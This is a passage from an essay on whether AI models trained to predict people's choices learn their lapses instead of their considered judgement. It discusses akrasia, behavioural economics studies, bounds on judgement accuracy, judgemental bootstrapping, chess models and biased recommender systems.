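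Davidson and Bratman agree that a free and intentional choice can go against the person's own assessment of the reasons. Davidson later identified intentions with unconditional judgements, so on his theory the drinker's unconditional judgement favours the drink. A model that learns from the drinker's behaviour learns that judgement and can miss the all-things-considered one, which is usually closer to what the drinker would decide on reflection. Some philosophers, however, think that akratic acts can be wiser than the judgements they go against.

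### Holton's alternative

Richard Holton argues that weakness of will is different from akrasia. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat. A resolution here is an intention that someone forms because they expect to be tempted later.

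For example, a woman knows on Monday that she will feel tired on Tuesday evening, so she resolves in advance to go running then anyway. When Tuesday evening comes she is tired, decides that a rest would do her more good, and stays at home. She is not akratic on Davidson's definition, because when she acts she thinks staying at home is better. She is weak-willed on Holton's account, because she gave up the resolution out of tiredness, which is what she made it to guard against. She would be neither akratic nor weak-willed if she had stayed at home because she broke her leg that morning.

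Holton's account covers a kind of lapse that the test for akrasia misses. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) explains that Holton thinks temptation often changes a person's judgement. If a tester asked the runner on Tuesday evening what it would be best to do, she would sincerely answer that she should stay at home. Staying at home would still be a lapse if she would have gone running after thinking it over without being swayed by tiredness.

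Resolutions can also leave evidence, such as a calendar entry or a message to a friend, which momentary judgements rarely do. But a resolution is not always a considered judgement. Holton gives the example of someone who resolves, out of curiosity, to drink no water for two days. It would be sensible to give up that resolution. He also thinks there is no purely descriptive way to decide when revising a resolution is unreasonable, so a tester can't simply count broken resolutions as lapses.

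A person can also keep a resolution for too long. In *Strong-willed Akrasia*, Yao discusses people who are strong-willed in acting against their own best judgement. The runner would be one of them if she hurt her knee, judged that she ought to rest it, and ran anyway because she had said she would.

Holton originally claimed that his account captures what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will, and that akrasia is a philosophers' invention. *What in the world is weakness of will?*, a later paper, keeps the distinction between the two but calls that claim rash, since it is open to empirical challenge. The distinction is useful to a tester regardless of which one is called weakness of will.

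### Snacks chosen a week ahead

The clearest experiment on this gap also has the lowest stakes. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either a healthy one (apples and bananas) or an unhealthy one (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). The researchers approached people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and told them which of these times the snack would arrive. A week later they came back with all the snacks and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked people what they wanted right away.

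About half of the participants had chosen a healthy snack in advance, and 62% to 82% of them, depending on the group, switched to an unhealthy one. Of those who had first chosen an unhealthy snack, at most 8% switched to a healthy one. In the group that made both choices just after lunch, these percentages work out to 23 people switching to an unhealthy snack and one switching to a healthy one. If people's preferences had been stable and their choices had only varied at random, the two numbers would have been about equal.

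The researchers explain the pattern with a standard model in which people discount everything that isn't immediate. Suppose an unhealthy snack is worth 100 points now and 100 later, while a healthy one is worth 25 now and 200 later. Suppose also that people count future points at half their value. On the spot, the two options are worth:

healthy: 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125

unhealthy: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

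When people choose a week ahead, all the points are in the future, so everything is halved:

healthy: 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5

unhealthy: 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100

The person prefers the unhealthy snack when choosing on the spot and the healthy one when choosing in advance, although the value they place on each snack stays the same.

Calling the later choice a mistake means giving the earlier one more authority. One reason to do so is that the earlier choice gives no extra weight to a pleasure just because it is close. Failure to predict appetite doesn't fully explain the shift, which appeared even among people who were equally hungry, or equally full, on both occasions. Ordinary changes of mind also explain it poorly, since they should have led more people to switch back to fruit.

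But temporary influences affected the earlier choice too. Among people who expected their snack late in the afternoon, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose in advance picked an unhealthy one, compared with about 55% of those who had just had lunch. Someone's hunger today shouldn't much affect what they choose to eat a week later, so some of the advance choices were probably lapses as well. It is also easy to choose a healthy snack when you don't have to eat it until the following week.

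### Gym contracts

In the second case, people lost money. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied the billing and attendance records of 7,752 members of three New England gyms over three years. Members could pay per visit, sign an annual contract, or take a monthly contract that renewed automatically until they cancelled.

The researchers examined 866 people who took a monthly contract without an employer's subsidy and paid at least $70 a month. These members came an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months, which works out at $17.27 a visit. A ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit, and 80% would have saved money by paying per visit. Early joiners lost an average of $614 over their whole membership, out of $1,423 spent.

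One reason seems to be that people expect to exercise more than they do. In a separate survey, 48 gym-goers at a shopping mall expected to make an average of 9.5 visits the next month, while the members in the records averaged 4.17. The researchers then tested for a mistaken belief by asking the 48 to imagine going only five times a month. Given this more realistic figure, 30 of them preferred the ten-visit pass, which was the cheaper option. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers never saw how often the people surveyed went to the gym.

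The default also affected whether members stayed. Fourteen months after joining, members who had started on a monthly contract were 17% more likely to be enrolled than those who had started on an annual one, which ended unless they renewed it. One would expect the opposite, because monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave. A shortage of cash can't easily explain why annual members left, because they could have switched to monthly payments and the researchers would still have counted them as enrolled. Monthly members also let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187.

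DellaVigna and Malmendier considered nine explanations, including forgetfulness, pressure from sales staff and dislike of paying per visit. They favour overconfidence, either about future self-control or about getting things done. Some members may have knowingly chosen a flat fee to push themselves to go. But the researchers calculated that people who understood their own weakness this well would typically delay cancelling by days, not months.

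This can be called a mistake because members paid more for the same number of visits. The case is stronger later in the membership than at the start, because a new member can't know how often they will go, while someone who has paid for six months can look at their own attendance. It is less clear which choice was the mistake, because the same records fit two descriptions. If a member would on reflection want to exercise twice a week, signing the contract was sensible and the mistake was staying at home on the evenings they skipped. If they would on reflection rather stay at home, they were mistaken to sign the contract.

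### Time on social media

A third experiment let people restrict their own future behaviour. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an app that measured their phone use. The researchers focused on web browsers and five popular services, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

Researchers gave a randomly chosen group the option to set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people couldn't raise it when they wanted to keep scrolling, although some could get extra time after a short delay. Nobody received money for using the limits, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use of six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

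The researchers also paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests part of the original use was habit. The response to such a small payment is also evidence that much of the use was not compulsive.

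Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as consuming more than you would have chosen for yourself in advance. They fitted a mathematical model to the results and estimate that such problems account for 31% of use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes from the limits alone because using an app today makes people want it more later, so removing the self-control problem would also gradually weaken the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price, and it comes from volunteers who answered social media advertisements early in the pandemic.

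As with the snacks, calling the extra use a mistake means favouring the earlier decision over the later one. There is better reason to do that here, because people kept their limits for weeks after experiencing them. On average they were also willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to them. Both groups reported that their phone use was closer to their ideal. But the survey had encouraged people to set limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect the limits would have had less effect without this guidance. Some participants may also have named the ideal they thought they ought to have.

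### Random and systematic errors

Random errors limit how well any model can predict someone's choices. If the office worker would always choose fruit on reflection, but buys chocolate at random on one afternoon in five, more data about her won't help a model predict which afternoons those will be.

Suppose instead that she buys chocolate on one afternoon in five because her meetings overrun on those days. This is a systematic error, and a model with access to her calendar could predict every purchase. Without the calendar, the same purchases might look random, so how much of someone's behaviour seems random depends partly on what the record includes.

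Most of the causes above can produce systematic errors. A false belief lasts until someone corrects it, a default has a similar effect each time, and hunger tends to come at the same time of day. Habits are especially easy to predict. Akrasia and compulsion can be systematic too, if the same temptation keeps producing the same result.

The snack experiment gives an idea of how much a model could gain by learning such a pattern. In the group that made both choices just after lunch, a model that predicted each person would stick to their advance choice would have been right about 26 of the 50 final choices, while a model that knew nothing about the people and always predicted an unhealthy snack would have been right about 35.

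## Why a high score can reward copying a person's mistakes

In the snack experiment, a model that always predicted an unhealthy snack would have beaten one that relied on people's advance choices. If those choices were closer to people's considered judgement, choice accuracy ranks the two models the wrong way round. The same thing can happen wherever people repeat their mistakes:

1. Some lapses are systematic.
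2. A model with data on the conditions in which they recur can learn to predict them.
3. Choice accuracy counts every correct prediction, including a correct prediction of a lapse.
4. A model that learns the lapses will therefore score higher than one that knows only the person's considered judgement.

The third step is true by definition, but the first two are claims about people and models that could be false. Both look plausible in the case of smoking. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, point out that most smokers want to quit, yet a model of a smoker's shopping would score well by predicting another packet next week. That success is easy to misread because, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) explains, if a systematic bias keeps someone from choosing an option they prefer, an observer may conclude that they don't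 prefer it.

### The smart pantry

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and orders food to match. It never forgets the milk, and it finds new foods the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and until now has coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry's records show that the owner eats whatever Doritos are there, so it orders large bags, and then more of them. The owner eats far more Doritos than they want to, even though the manufacturer only wants owners to be happy with the pantry in the long run.

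Unlike the pantry, which changes what its owner eats, a model scored on past decisions cannot influence those decisions. But a test on past decisions would still not have revealed the pantry's problem, because a prediction that the owner would finish every bag would have been correct.

Kleinberg et al. argue that more years of eating records would improve the pantry's predictions of what its owner will eat, but that the designers can't work out what the owner wants without an account of how people's wants lead to their behaviour. They call this an inversion problem, because one has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state that nobody has measured. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back, but the crew needs the physics of sound in water to turn that time into a distance, and longer recordings can't replace the physics. Comparing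 different versions of the pantry won't reveal what the owner wants if the designers judge each version by how well it predicts eating.

Experiments have the same limitation if the outcome they measure is still behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love the crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. The paper applies this idea in a mathematical model of someone browsing a website. The person goes straight on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to their impulsive side, and their reflective side decides whether to leave only when it doesn't. If a new design makes visits longer, the content may have become more valuable, or the impulsive side may be making more of the decisions. A company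 can't tell which by randomly assigning users to the old and new designs and comparing the length of their visits.

More data from one setting can also hide the effect of that setting. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of two retirement plans, one that takes contributions from future pay rises and one that takes them from current pay. People save more in the first. A model trained on the first plan would infer that people prefer to save a lot, and one trained on the second that they prefer to save little. Each model could predict well in its own plan, even if the employees in both would want the same thing on reflection.

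Besides the person's record, a language model can draw on what it has learned from a great deal of writing about why people do things. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked to explain a choice in words. That knowledge might help a model recognise a lapse, but if it then predicts what the person would have wanted to do instead of what they did, it loses a point.

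### A worked example with 100 choices

Suppose a woman decides on 100 evenings whether to watch another episode of a series, and a tester holds out all 100 decisions. Twenty are lapses. She makes 15 of the 100 decisions after 11 p.m., and each time she watches another episode although on reflection she would have gone to bed. The other five lapses follow no pattern.

Model A predicts her considered judgement every time. It is right about the 80 choices that matched her judgement and wrong about the 20 lapses. Model B makes the same predictions before 11 p.m., but after that it always predicts another episode, so it gets 15 more choices right than Model A.

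| | Choice accuracy | Judgement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 100% |
| Model B | 95% | 85% |

A tester who has only the record of her choices would pick Model B. If Model B controlled her television, it would start another episode on 15 nights when she would rather have gone to sleep.

More data could make this worse. Suppose the other five lapses did have a cause, such as a bad day at work, and the tester gave Model B access to her work email. Model B could then predict all 100 choices, and its judgement accuracy would fall from 85% to 80%.

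### How far the score limits judgement accuracy

A tester who doesn't know which choices were lapses may still have an estimate of how many there were. The tester can use that estimate and the model's score to calculate upper and lower limits on how often the model matches the person's considered judgement.

Let *e* be the share of choices that the model gets wrong and *p* the share that are lapses. Let *b* be the share where both are true, so that the model is wrong about a choice that was itself a lapse. With only two options, a model that wrongly predicts a lapse must have predicted the considered judgement. Its prediction therefore matches the person's judgement in two situations:

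- The model is right about the choice, and the choice was not a lapse. To get this share, subtract the errors and the lapses from one, then add back the overlap, which the subtraction counted twice: 1 − e − p + b.
- The model is wrong about the choice, and the choice was a lapse. This share is b.

Adding them gives:

judgement accuracy = 1 − e − p + 2b

The tester doesn't know b, but it can't be larger than e or p. Setting it to the smaller of the two gives the highest possible judgement accuracy, 1 − |e − p|. The lowest comes from making the overlap as small as possible. If e and p add up to less than one, the overlap can be zero, and judgement accuracy is then 1 − e − p. If they add up to more than one, they must overlap in at least e + p − 1 of the cases, and the formula gives e + p − 1. So in general:

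|1 − e − p| ≤ judgement accuracy ≤ 1 − |e − p|

Statisticians have long used limits of this kind. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) describes bounds for misclassified outcomes as classical and cites 1995 work by Horowitz and Manski.

If 20% of the choices are lapses, a model that scores 95% must have a judgement accuracy between 75% and 85%. Model B is at the top of this range because all five of its errors fall on lapses. A model at the bottom would reproduce all 20 lapses and be wrong about five choices that the woman would stand by. A score of 80% allows a judgement accuracy anywhere from 60% to 100%. A higher score rules out the worst models, but above 80% it also rules out the best ones. A model that predicts every choice correctly has a judgement accuracy of exactly 80%, the same as the woman's own.

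If p is the lapse rate, any score above 1 − p proves that the model is reproducing some lapses. The woman's choices matched her judgement in 80 of 100 cases, so a model that predicts 95 of them correctly must have predicted at least 15 lapses. To calculate this, the tester needs the lapse rate for the same choices that were scored, and in practice that rate is uncertain. If the tester knows only that it is between 10% and 30%, a model that scores 95% could match her judgement on anywhere from 65% to 95% of the choices.

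Knowing more about the model can narrow the range. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older test that is sometimes wrong. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the upper limit on the new test's performance can be lower if the new test tends to repeat the older test's mistakes. For the woman's choices, if a tester knows that a model reproduces at least half of her lapses, then b is at most p/2. For a model with a score of 80%, this lowers the highest possible judgement accuracy from 100% to 80%.

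With more than two options, a model can be wrong about both the choice and the judgement. If an office worker buys chocolate but would have bought fruit on reflection, a model that predicts crisps matches neither. The upper limit on agreement with the judgement stays the same, because the model might still predict fruit whenever it misses a lapse. The lower limit becomes 1 − e − p, or zero if that is negative. With a 95% score and 20% lapses, the model could still match the judgement 75% to 85% of the time, but if all its errors fall on lapses, the figure could now be anywhere from 80% to 85%. A score above 1 − p still proves that the model reproduces lapses, provided it makes a single prediction each time. This doesn't hold for a top-five list like the one in the Amazon test, which can include both the chocolate and the fruit.

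### Do models really learn people's mistakes?

The best evidence comes from a more mundane kind of error, listing products in the wrong category. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) collected about 500,000 product titles from the online marketplace Allegro, 15% of which users had put in the wrong category. The correct categories came from experts or customer complaints. The researchers trained models on the users' categories, including the mistakes, and tested them on mislabelled products they had not trained on. The models gave up to 70% of these products the same wrong category the user had. When the researchers instead replaced 15% of the correct categories with random ones, the models repeated almost none of the errors.

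Real mistakes were easier to learn than random ones because they followed patterns. For example, users often listed all-season car tyres as summer tyres. Real mistakes also reduced accuracy more. Measured against the correct categories, the basic model was 74.9% accurate when trained on clean data, 72.0% with random mistakes and 63.7% with real ones. None of the established methods for handling bad labels helped much with the real mistakes. However, these models learned from many people's mistakes, and a single person's record contains far fewer examples of any one mistake.

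Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a close parallel to Models A and B. They looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets, including ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and asked people to check the suspected errors. Larger models had become better at predicting the labellers' choices, including their mistakes, so on the mislabelled examples they matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often.

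Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison using decisions, with language models in place of people. They told the models how much weight to give their own earnings, another player's earnings, inequality and the environment, and had them play three economic games. The researchers therefore knew the intended priorities, which they rarely would with people. They then tried to predict the models' choices in new scenarios. Using the models' other choices to estimate both their priorities and their departures from optimal play generally worked better than assuming they acted optimally on their instructions. These departures included planning only one step ahead and repeating the last move.

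Even when the researchers estimated those departures, keeping the priorities fixed at the intended values made the predictions worse. In a game about sharing a common resource, players told to care only about the environment behaved, on average, as if they gave it a weight of 0.42 out of 1. So the most accurate model of someone's choices can be the wrong model of what they were supposed to value. It is hard to say what this implies for people, since an instruction is not a considered judgement and the players may never have fully adopted it.

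### Rare, random and occasional lapses

The argument matters little if lapses are rare. If only 1% of the woman's choices were lapses, a model with a 95% score would have a judgement accuracy between 94% and 96%, and the tester could ignore the difference. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change how models ranked overall, even on ImageNet, where about 6% of the labels were wrong. But they calculated that if the share of mislabelled images in that test rose by 6%, a smaller model would overtake a larger one on the corrected labels.

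The argument is also weak if lapses are random. If the woman's 20 lapses were equally likely on any evening, the best strategy would be to predict her judgement every time, and Model A would be hard to beat. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on what the right answer is, and that the right answer is always the most common label. Under these assumptions, a model that is always right gets the highest possible score on the flawed labels, which is one minus the error rate.

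More data does help with errors like these. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with eight cases whose labels are each wrong a quarter of the time. A model that perfectly fits eight labels gets 75% of the true answers right. With 32 labels for the same cases, some contradict each other, so the model can't fit them all, and its best fit gets every true answer right.

A model scored on accuracy gains by predicting a systematic lapse only if the lapse happens more than half the time in some recognisable situation. Suppose the woman gave in on 40% of late nights. Predicting that she follows her judgement every late night would be right 60% of the time, so predicting a lapse instead would lower the score. A model scored with log loss would still gain by learning the pattern, because the best model would give a lapse a probability of 0.4, although it would still treat her going to bed as more likely.

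This weakens one of Kleinberg et al.'s examples. They argue that an algorithm trained to predict radiologists' diagnoses will automate the radiologists' biases too, including the effects of fatigue, and cite evidence that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. But if a radiologist misreads 4% of X-rays in the morning and 5% in the evening, the right diagnosis is still by far the most likely at both times. The algorithm would copy the errors only on kinds of X-ray that tired radiologists usually misread. Kleinberg et al.'s example of baseball umpires is stronger. Umpires call strikes in an area shorter and wider than the official zone, so an algorithm trained on their calls would learn the wrong zone.

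A good average can hide such cases. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires labels to be informative about the truth in every kind of case, not just to agree with it on average. The woman's choices match her judgement 80% of the time, but after 11 p.m. she always watches another episode, so her late choices reveal nothing about what she would want.

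### What a low score means

Digital twins lost points for being more rational than their originals, but a twin that misunderstood its original would lose points too, so a low score isn't a sign of wisdom. A model could also match Model A's 80% by reproducing all 20 of the woman's lapses and getting 20 of her sound choices wrong, and its judgement accuracy would then be 60%. A much lower score rules out good judgement, because a model that predicts only half of her choices correctly can't have a judgement accuracy above 70%. A developer who says that a low-scoring model understands people better than they understand themselves needs other evidence.

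### When a prediction of behaviour is what one wants

Sometimes a model should predict people's lapses. If a canteen manager orders less chocolate because the staff would, on reflection, prefer fruit, the canteen will run out of chocolate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes between inferring someone's preferences from their actions in order to imitate them and doing so to find out what they want. Whether the inferred preferences are the person's real ones matters a great deal for the second purpose, but not for the first, as long as they improve the imitation.

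Someone might also want a warning before a lapse. Model A could never give one, because it never predicts that the woman will act against her judgement. Model B can predict that she will watch another episode at midnight, but its prediction doesn't show whether she would regret it. An assistant with both models could warn her whenever they disagree. In the example, it would give 15 justified warnings and miss the five lapses that follow no pattern. Choice accuracy is a fair test of how well Model B predicts what she will do, and Model B is more useful here because it has learned her mistakes.

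## What happened where choices could be checked against a second standard

The example of the woman watching a series late at night specified her 20 lapses, but real records don't label lapses. In a few fields, though, researchers have had a second source of information about the same decisions, so they could compare a model of people's choices with it.

The second standard can be the correct answer, such as the best move in a chess position, or an outcome, such as whether a patient is in pain. Occasionally it is what people say they want when they stop to think, and only this is evidence about considered judgement. Someone can think carefully, use all the information available, and still play the wrong move or make the wrong diagnosis, so an error doesn't show that they departed from their considered judgement.

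### Models that outperform the expert they copy

Some of the best evidence for learning from people's choices is more than fifty years old. Psychologists found that a simple model of an expert's decisions can be more accurate than the expert, and they call the method judgemental bootstrapping.

For example, a manager might score job applicants out of 100. A researcher collects a few hundred of her scores, along with facts such as each applicant's test results and years of experience, and finds the weighted sum of those facts that comes closest to her scores. The researcher then uses this model to score new applicants in her place. The researcher builds the model without any information about which applicants turned out to be good at the job.

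A model of the manager's judgement can be better than the manager herself because she is inconsistent. She is harsher when she is tired, and she might give the same application 60 one day and 68 the next. Her moods have nothing to do with the applicants, so their effects mostly cancel out when the researcher fits the weights, and the model reflects her view of what matters in an applicant without most of the random error.

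Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested models of 29 clinical psychologists' judgements. Each psychologist had used personality questionnaire results to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the questionnaire's 11 scales to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the models' predictions with the patients' existing diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models.

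The improvement is small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologist they came from. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, 72% of the models still did better.

He also describes a 1961 experiment in which people spent many trials learning a complicated rule about shapes, sizes and colours. By the end, one participant's answers correlated 0.84 with the right ones. A weighted sum fitted to that participant's answers reached 0.89, even though the experimenters' rule was not a weighted sum.

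Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements (the published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks). In the 2007 version, people's judgements correlated 0.55 on average with the true answer, compared with 0.64 for the models of those people. The models were more accurate on average in every category of task and person they examined, including experts. The difference was largest when people were inconsistent and the outcome was easy to predict. Karelaia and Hogarth did not test the models on new cases, so the 0.64 may be somewhat too high, but Goldberg's test on new patients suggests that the advantage is real.

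These models would also do well on a test against held-out choices. Goldberg reports that for many kinds of clinical decision, a weighted sum predicts an expert's judgements about as well as the expert's own consistency allows. Such a test counts any disagreement with the expert as an error by the model, although the model is on average closer to the truth.

A model may outperform an expert without having captured the expert's thinking. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even weighted sums with random weights are better than real judges, once someone has coded each piece of information so that it has a steady relationship with the outcome. If he was right, much of the benefit comes from adding up relevant facts the same way every time, which a model could do with very little information about what the expert considers important.

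### Why the improvement stops at systematic error

Suppose the manager also gives ten extra points to anyone who went to her old university. If the model's data include the applicant's university, the model will learn to add the ten points too. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information and give it the wrong weight, a model of their judgements will also give it the wrong weight.

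The mathematics behind bootstrapping shows how much this matters. Three correlations determine most of an expert's accuracy:

- **Match** is the correlation between the expert's weighted sum and the best possible weighted sum for predicting the outcome.
- **Predictability** is how well that best weighted sum predicts the outcome.
- **Consistency** is how closely the expert's actual judgements follow the expert's own weighted sum.

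Leaving aside patterns that a weighted sum can't represent, the expert's accuracy is the product of all three. The model always follows its weights, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is just match times predictability. In Goldberg's data the averages were 0.68, 0.46 and 0.77:

psychologist: 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24

model: 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31

The psychologists actually reached 0.28, because they also noticed some valid patterns that no weighted sum could represent. A model loses those patterns, but in this case its consistency more than made up for the loss.

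Bootstrapping does not improve the match. If the psychologists had given every scale the best possible weight, the match would have been 1 and their models would have reached 0.46. The table shows the same comparison for both studies.

| | People's own judgements | Models of those people | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Average of 259 tasks | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

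Removing the inconsistency gained 0.03 in the first study and 0.09 in the second. Correcting the weights would have gained another 0.15 in each. The 0.15 figure somewhat overstates people's mistakes, because researchers estimate each person's weights from a limited number of judgements, and noise in those estimates also lowers the match.

After accounting for how predictable the tasks were, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their own weights more consistently than novices did, but that their weights were no closer to the best ones. A model of an expert may therefore remove less random error than a model of a novice, while reproducing just as much systematic error.

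Another way to remove random error is to average several people's judgements. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the typical model's, and fitting a model to that average did not improve it. Averaging works for diagnoses because everyone is trying to get the same answer, but it wouldn't show what one person wants, since other people want different things.

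The second standard in these studies is the correct answer or an outcome. In Goldberg's case it was a diagnosis, which is itself a professional's judgement. Removing random error probably also brings a model closer to the expert's considered judgement, because few people would on reflection want their decisions to depend on how tired they were. It is harder to say whether wrong weights are part of that judgement. A psychologist who relies on an uninformative scale because textbooks recommend it might still rely on it after careful thought. A model that copies this would match the psychologist's considered judgement but get the diagnosis wrong. By contrast, if the manager would be embarrassed to discover her ten extra points, each decision they changed was a departure from her considered judgement.

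### Chess players and their blunders

Chess is a convenient place to look for copied mistakes. Websites record hundreds of millions of games, and chess programs play far better than any human, so researchers can use them to check almost any move.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues tried to predict the moves people make in chess, good or bad. They first tried 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could search. The stronger versions were better at predicting players of almost every level, although they play far better than those players. Limiting an engine's search makes it play worse, but not in the way people do, and the best move is a good guess if you don't know how someone tends to go wrong.

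The researchers then built Maia, a neural network trained on human games to predict the move a person is likely to play. They trained nine versions, each on games between players of similar skill, and tested them on around 500,000 positions from each skill level. They left out opening moves, which players often memorise, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. Maia predicted human moves much better than the engines, and each version was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on.

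*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia matches players' moves over 50% of the time, which is impressive given that a player has more than 30 possible moves on an average turn. By the bound on judgement accuracy, though, this rate would prove that Maia copies mistakes only if players made mistakes on nearly half their moves. A higher match rate than an engine's doesn't prove that Maia copies mistakes either, because many positions have several good moves and Maia could be better at guessing which of them a person will prefer.

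McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied mistakes more directly by training a separate network to predict whether a player was about to make a blunder (a serious mistake). It did significantly better than the simpler methods they compared it with. It also did better than those methods at predicting whether a significant share of players would go wrong in positions that hundreds of people had faced.

It is possible to predict when blunders are likely, but harder to predict which blunder someone will make. If a position has only one safe move, even a player who moves at random will probably blunder. A model has copied a mistake only if it picks the same bad move as the person. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a later model that takes both players' skill into account, and compares its accuracy on moves according to how much they reduced the player's chance of winning. The new model was more accurate than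 all versions of the original across most of that range, on mistakes as well as good moves, so part of its improvement was in predicting people's errors.

*Modeling the Centaur* also checked whether Maia had picked up habits that chess writers attribute to humans, such as a preference for advancing over retreating and for rules taught in chess clubs. It compared Maia with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Most of these habits seemed to appear in Maia's moves, but Maia avoided backward moves no more than Leela did.

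*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia in predicting human moves, achieved by modelling how players think. The original versions of Maia model typical players at a given level, so they learn the mistakes common at that level. In 2022, researchers produced models of individual players, which is closer to the test of a digital twin. Such a model could in principle learn that a particular player keeps overlooking attacks by the opponent's bishops.

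Here the second standard is correctness. Nearly every chess player wants to win, so the engine's move is usually the one that would serve the player best. But a beginner could study a position for an hour without finding it. To measure considered judgement, a researcher would have to show players the same positions again, with plenty of time and no engine, and record what they chose. Some of the original blunders would disappear because they were lapses, but others would remain because the player didn't know any better.

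### Friends' posts on Facebook

An audit of Facebook by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2022) comes closer to comparing choices with considered judgement. As Kleinberg et al. describe it, the audit covered two algorithms that learn from users' behaviour. News Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. People You May Know suggests new friends based on how likely the user is to connect with them.

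In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by Black friends systematically lower for white users, and posts by white friends lower for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends much lower for Hindu users. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how interested the user was in the posts. Users often read only the first few posts, so they may never see a lower-ranked one.

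The researchers also asked users how much they would like to see different posts. In these deliberate ratings, users seemed to value posts from both groups of friends equally. The friend suggestions did not show the bias found in News Feed. Kleinberg et al. attribute this difference to people scrolling through posts quickly and almost automatically, but thinking more before they add a friend.

Suppose a user would rate two posts equally if asked, but tends to stop scrolling for the one from a friend of her own ethnicity. An algorithm that predicts her behaviour correctly will put that post first. She then has less chance to engage with the other friend's posts, so the next round of data may make her seem even less interested in them.

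The two algorithms differ in more than how carefully people use them, so comparing them is not enough to show that haste causes the bias. Better evidence comes from a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender system, in which the bias seemed to increase when the researchers put participants under time pressure. This fits the definition of a lapse, since considered judgement excludes haste.

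This is the only one of these cases where the second standard is evidence of considered judgement, because the deliberate ratings are the person's own view. The evidence is still imperfect, since some users may have rated the posts equally to avoid looking prejudiced, or to avoid thinking of themselves that way. The time-pressure experiment avoids part of this problem because it compares choices with other choices rather than with ratings. But people given more time can also think more about how a choice will look.

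The findings are averages too, so they suggest that the algorithm ranks one group's posts too low overall but don't show which of a user's clicks were lapses. The difference in ranking also doesn't measure how accurately the algorithm predicts choices. An algorithm that ranked both groups' posts equally would probably be worse at predicting clicks, but to know by how much, a tester would have to score both rankings against the same held-out clicks.

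### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

Developers usually train algorithms to read knee X-rays using clinicians' assessments of joint damage. Pierson and colleagues (2021) compared this with training an algorithm on the pain patients reported. According to Kleinberg et al., the study shows that clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black patients and low-income patients. An algorithm that reproduced the clinicians' assessments perfectly would miss the same problems.

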